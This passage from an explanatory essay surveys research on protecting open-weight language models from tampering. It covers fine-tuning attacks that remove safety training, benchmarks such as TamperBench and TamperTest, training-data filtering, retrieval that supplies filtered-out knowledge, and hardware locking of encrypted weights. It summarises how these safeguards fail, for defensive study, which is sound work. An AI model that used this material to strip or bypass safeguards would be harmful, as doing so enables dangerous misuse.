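An average over many attacks is therefore a poor measure of security, because a holder can keep only his best result. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of working, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. The Xbox One attacker also relied on repeated attempts, but he had to restart a physical console each time, whereas a holder of weights can run all ten attempts at once on ten copies.

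Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had mostly hidden the dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. When they fine-tuned the model on text that excluded the restricted subject, its score on that subject largely recovered. That text could not have taught the model those facts, so they must still have been in the weights. An earlier release of the TAR model scored above 45 percent without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in a different format. The next release fixed this but also responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

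They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. That is enough for a shop if its alarm brings the police within ten minutes. But delaying someone who holds a model's weights by an afternoon gains the developer nothing, because nobody will come to recover the weights.

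### Training for longer

A holder can also keep fine-tuning past the point where the developer's tests stopped. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defences and sorts them by aim. Some, including TAR, try to prevent fine-tuning from making the model harmful. Others let the model become harmful but try to ruin its general abilities in the process. One of these, CTRAP, trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning would leave it repeating an error message in ordinary conversation.

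The researchers applied six of the defences to four models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Every model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model at the highest speed, the scores with each of the six defences ended within 0.013 of the score with no defence. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. A holder whose copy loses its abilities still has the original and can try again with gentler training.

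Developers could respond by simulating longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a method that makes this computationally practical. TAR simulates new attacks for every adjustment to the model, whereas PATCHER simulates one long attack, records how far it moved the weights, and reuses that record for many adjustments.

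The paper also gives a mathematical reason why longer simulations should help. Suppose the simulated attack lasts *s* steps and the real one lasts *r* steps, where *r* is at least as large as *s*. If each step is small, the relative error in the direction in which the developer adjusts the weights is at most about

*c* × *r* + *d* × (*r* − *s*)

where *c* and *d* depend on the model and the size of each step. A longer simulation reduces the second term, but the first depends only on the real attack. The holder chooses *r* after the developer has finished. This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a long attack will succeed, but the developer's guarantee gets weaker as the attack gets longer.

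In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded after one attack to 18 percent, from 56 percent with standard safety training. When the attacker used a different set of examples, the rates were 71 percent with PATCHER and 76 percent with standard training. The developer can't control which examples an attacker uses or how long the attack lasts.

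*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning were still brittle against methods that take fewer resources and involve no training.

### Two standard tests

Researchers used to test defences in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. They searched for the most effective settings for each attack and scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests.

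They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the most harmful-looking version of one model scored 18 percent on that test, down from 59. Such a model would comply with almost any request, but its answers might not be much use.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable, so size alone seems to offer no protection.

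TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences, and none withstood the full attacks. When they announced the project in February 2026, they named a method called Triplet as a leading defence in the abstract. In the later version, they dropped that ranking and concluded that current defences largely fail.

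Some defences did much better against a weak attack with few training steps and mostly harmless examples. One, Booster, reduced a model's harmfulness after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and can limit what those customers do, and could protect users who would otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured how quickly safeguards fail. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point they multiplied a safety score, *S*, by a capability score, *C*, and then added up the results over the whole attack:

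∫ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*

This measure is called the tamper resistance integral. Scaled to the length of the attack, it lies between 0 and 1. A model that fails at step 400 scores better than one that fails at step 50. A model can't score well by becoming useless.

Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. The best defended version of Llama 3 scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so that difference is too small to mean much. TAR came last with 0.145.

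TAR's safety score was 0.917 and its capability score was 0.144. Dahlgren and Muhamed define safety as the share of WMDP questions the model gets wrong, so random guessing would score 0.75. A score well above that suggests the model often failed to give a valid answer, which is not the same as lacking the knowledge.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini may owe its result to carefully prepared training text. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of training text directly by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

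Their filter searched every document for terms on a list. Documents with at least two of the terms went to a small AI model, which classified each one as dangerous or ordinary biology. This took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version removed every document the list had flagged, about 8 percent of the total. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' unrelated abilities.

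The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Unlike with TAR, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, which is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked it.

The attack still cost only about $100, assuming a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used less than 0.1 percent as much text as the 550 billion tokens the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

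They think finding the right text may be the harder part. Creating the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect. This would hinder an amateur more than a state with its own weapons scientists. If someone publishes the retrained model, others can use it without collecting the text themselves.

Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document may contain a few revealing sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

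The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was only about one 30th. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, but even the largest was very small by current standards. The 7,000-fold difference also doesn't measure how much computing power an attack would need, because a holder can build on what the model already knows instead of training one from scratch.

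### Supplying what is missing

A holder may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 biology questions they had written, with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An AI system that can search the web or a folder of papers could retrieve the missing knowledge itself.

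Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences survived when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text.

How serious this is depends on what the model adds, since a holder who has the right paper can read it himself. But he may not understand it or know which papers to look for, and a capable model could help with both. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be less helpful than one that knows the subject, but they know of no direct test of this on large models.

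Filtering is also less suitable for some dangers than others. Removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably stop a model from being abusive. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Filtering is also difficult to apply to cybersecurity because defenders need to know much of what attackers know.

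The evidence for filtering comes mainly from multiple-choice tests, which can mislead. On the standard biology questions in WMDP, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that models could guess, but even a good test doesn't show whether a model could help someone carry out a long project. Their models were also weaker than other open models of similar size. Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, so success may depend on how the developer filters.

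The developer also has to decide before training what to leave out, so filtering cannot help with a subject whose danger becomes clear only after release.

### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that some training methods have fundamental limits, and points researchers towards cryptography and changes to model design. One cryptographic approach, which Casper and colleagues call hardware locking, is to give customers the weights only in encrypted form and let approved hardware decrypt them.

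1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer.
2. The customer's chip sends the developer a signed attestation.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends a decryption key that only that chip can use.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area, runs the model there and releases only the answers.

The holder then has a file that he can copy but can't read or fine-tune. The approved software can include a filter, which he can't remove because the weights won't run without that software. The developer can also stop issuing keys if it discovers a problem, which partly restores the ability to recall a model.

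All of this depends on the chip, which has to decrypt the weights to use them. Researchers have broken the protected areas of server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. A sealed enclosure like the one proposed for FlexHEG might protect the weights better, but nobody has built a complete one.

The chip would also have to be more secure than one that only enforces a licence. Petrie's off-switch is meant to make unlocking each chip cost more than $100,000, which would be a serious obstacle for someone who needs 10,000 chips. But someone who wants a model's weights has to break into only one chip that runs it, and could then publish the decrypted file. The protection gets weaker as more customers receive the model, because an attacker can choose the worst-guarded machine.

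Homomorphic encryption would avoid this weakness, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are about a hundred times larger, and even those are small by current standards.

A developer can also give the customer most of the model and keep a few layers on its own server. The customer's machine then has to contact that server for every word it generates, which slows generation. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if they are only a small part of the model.

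None of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user can't run the whole model independently. Outside researchers would lose much of the freedom to study and modify the model that makes open weights valuable. Casper and colleagues therefore discuss them as possible trials before a full release, so that the developer could watch for misuse while it can still withdraw the model. They doubt hardware locking would be practical beyond niche uses, because it requires specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford.
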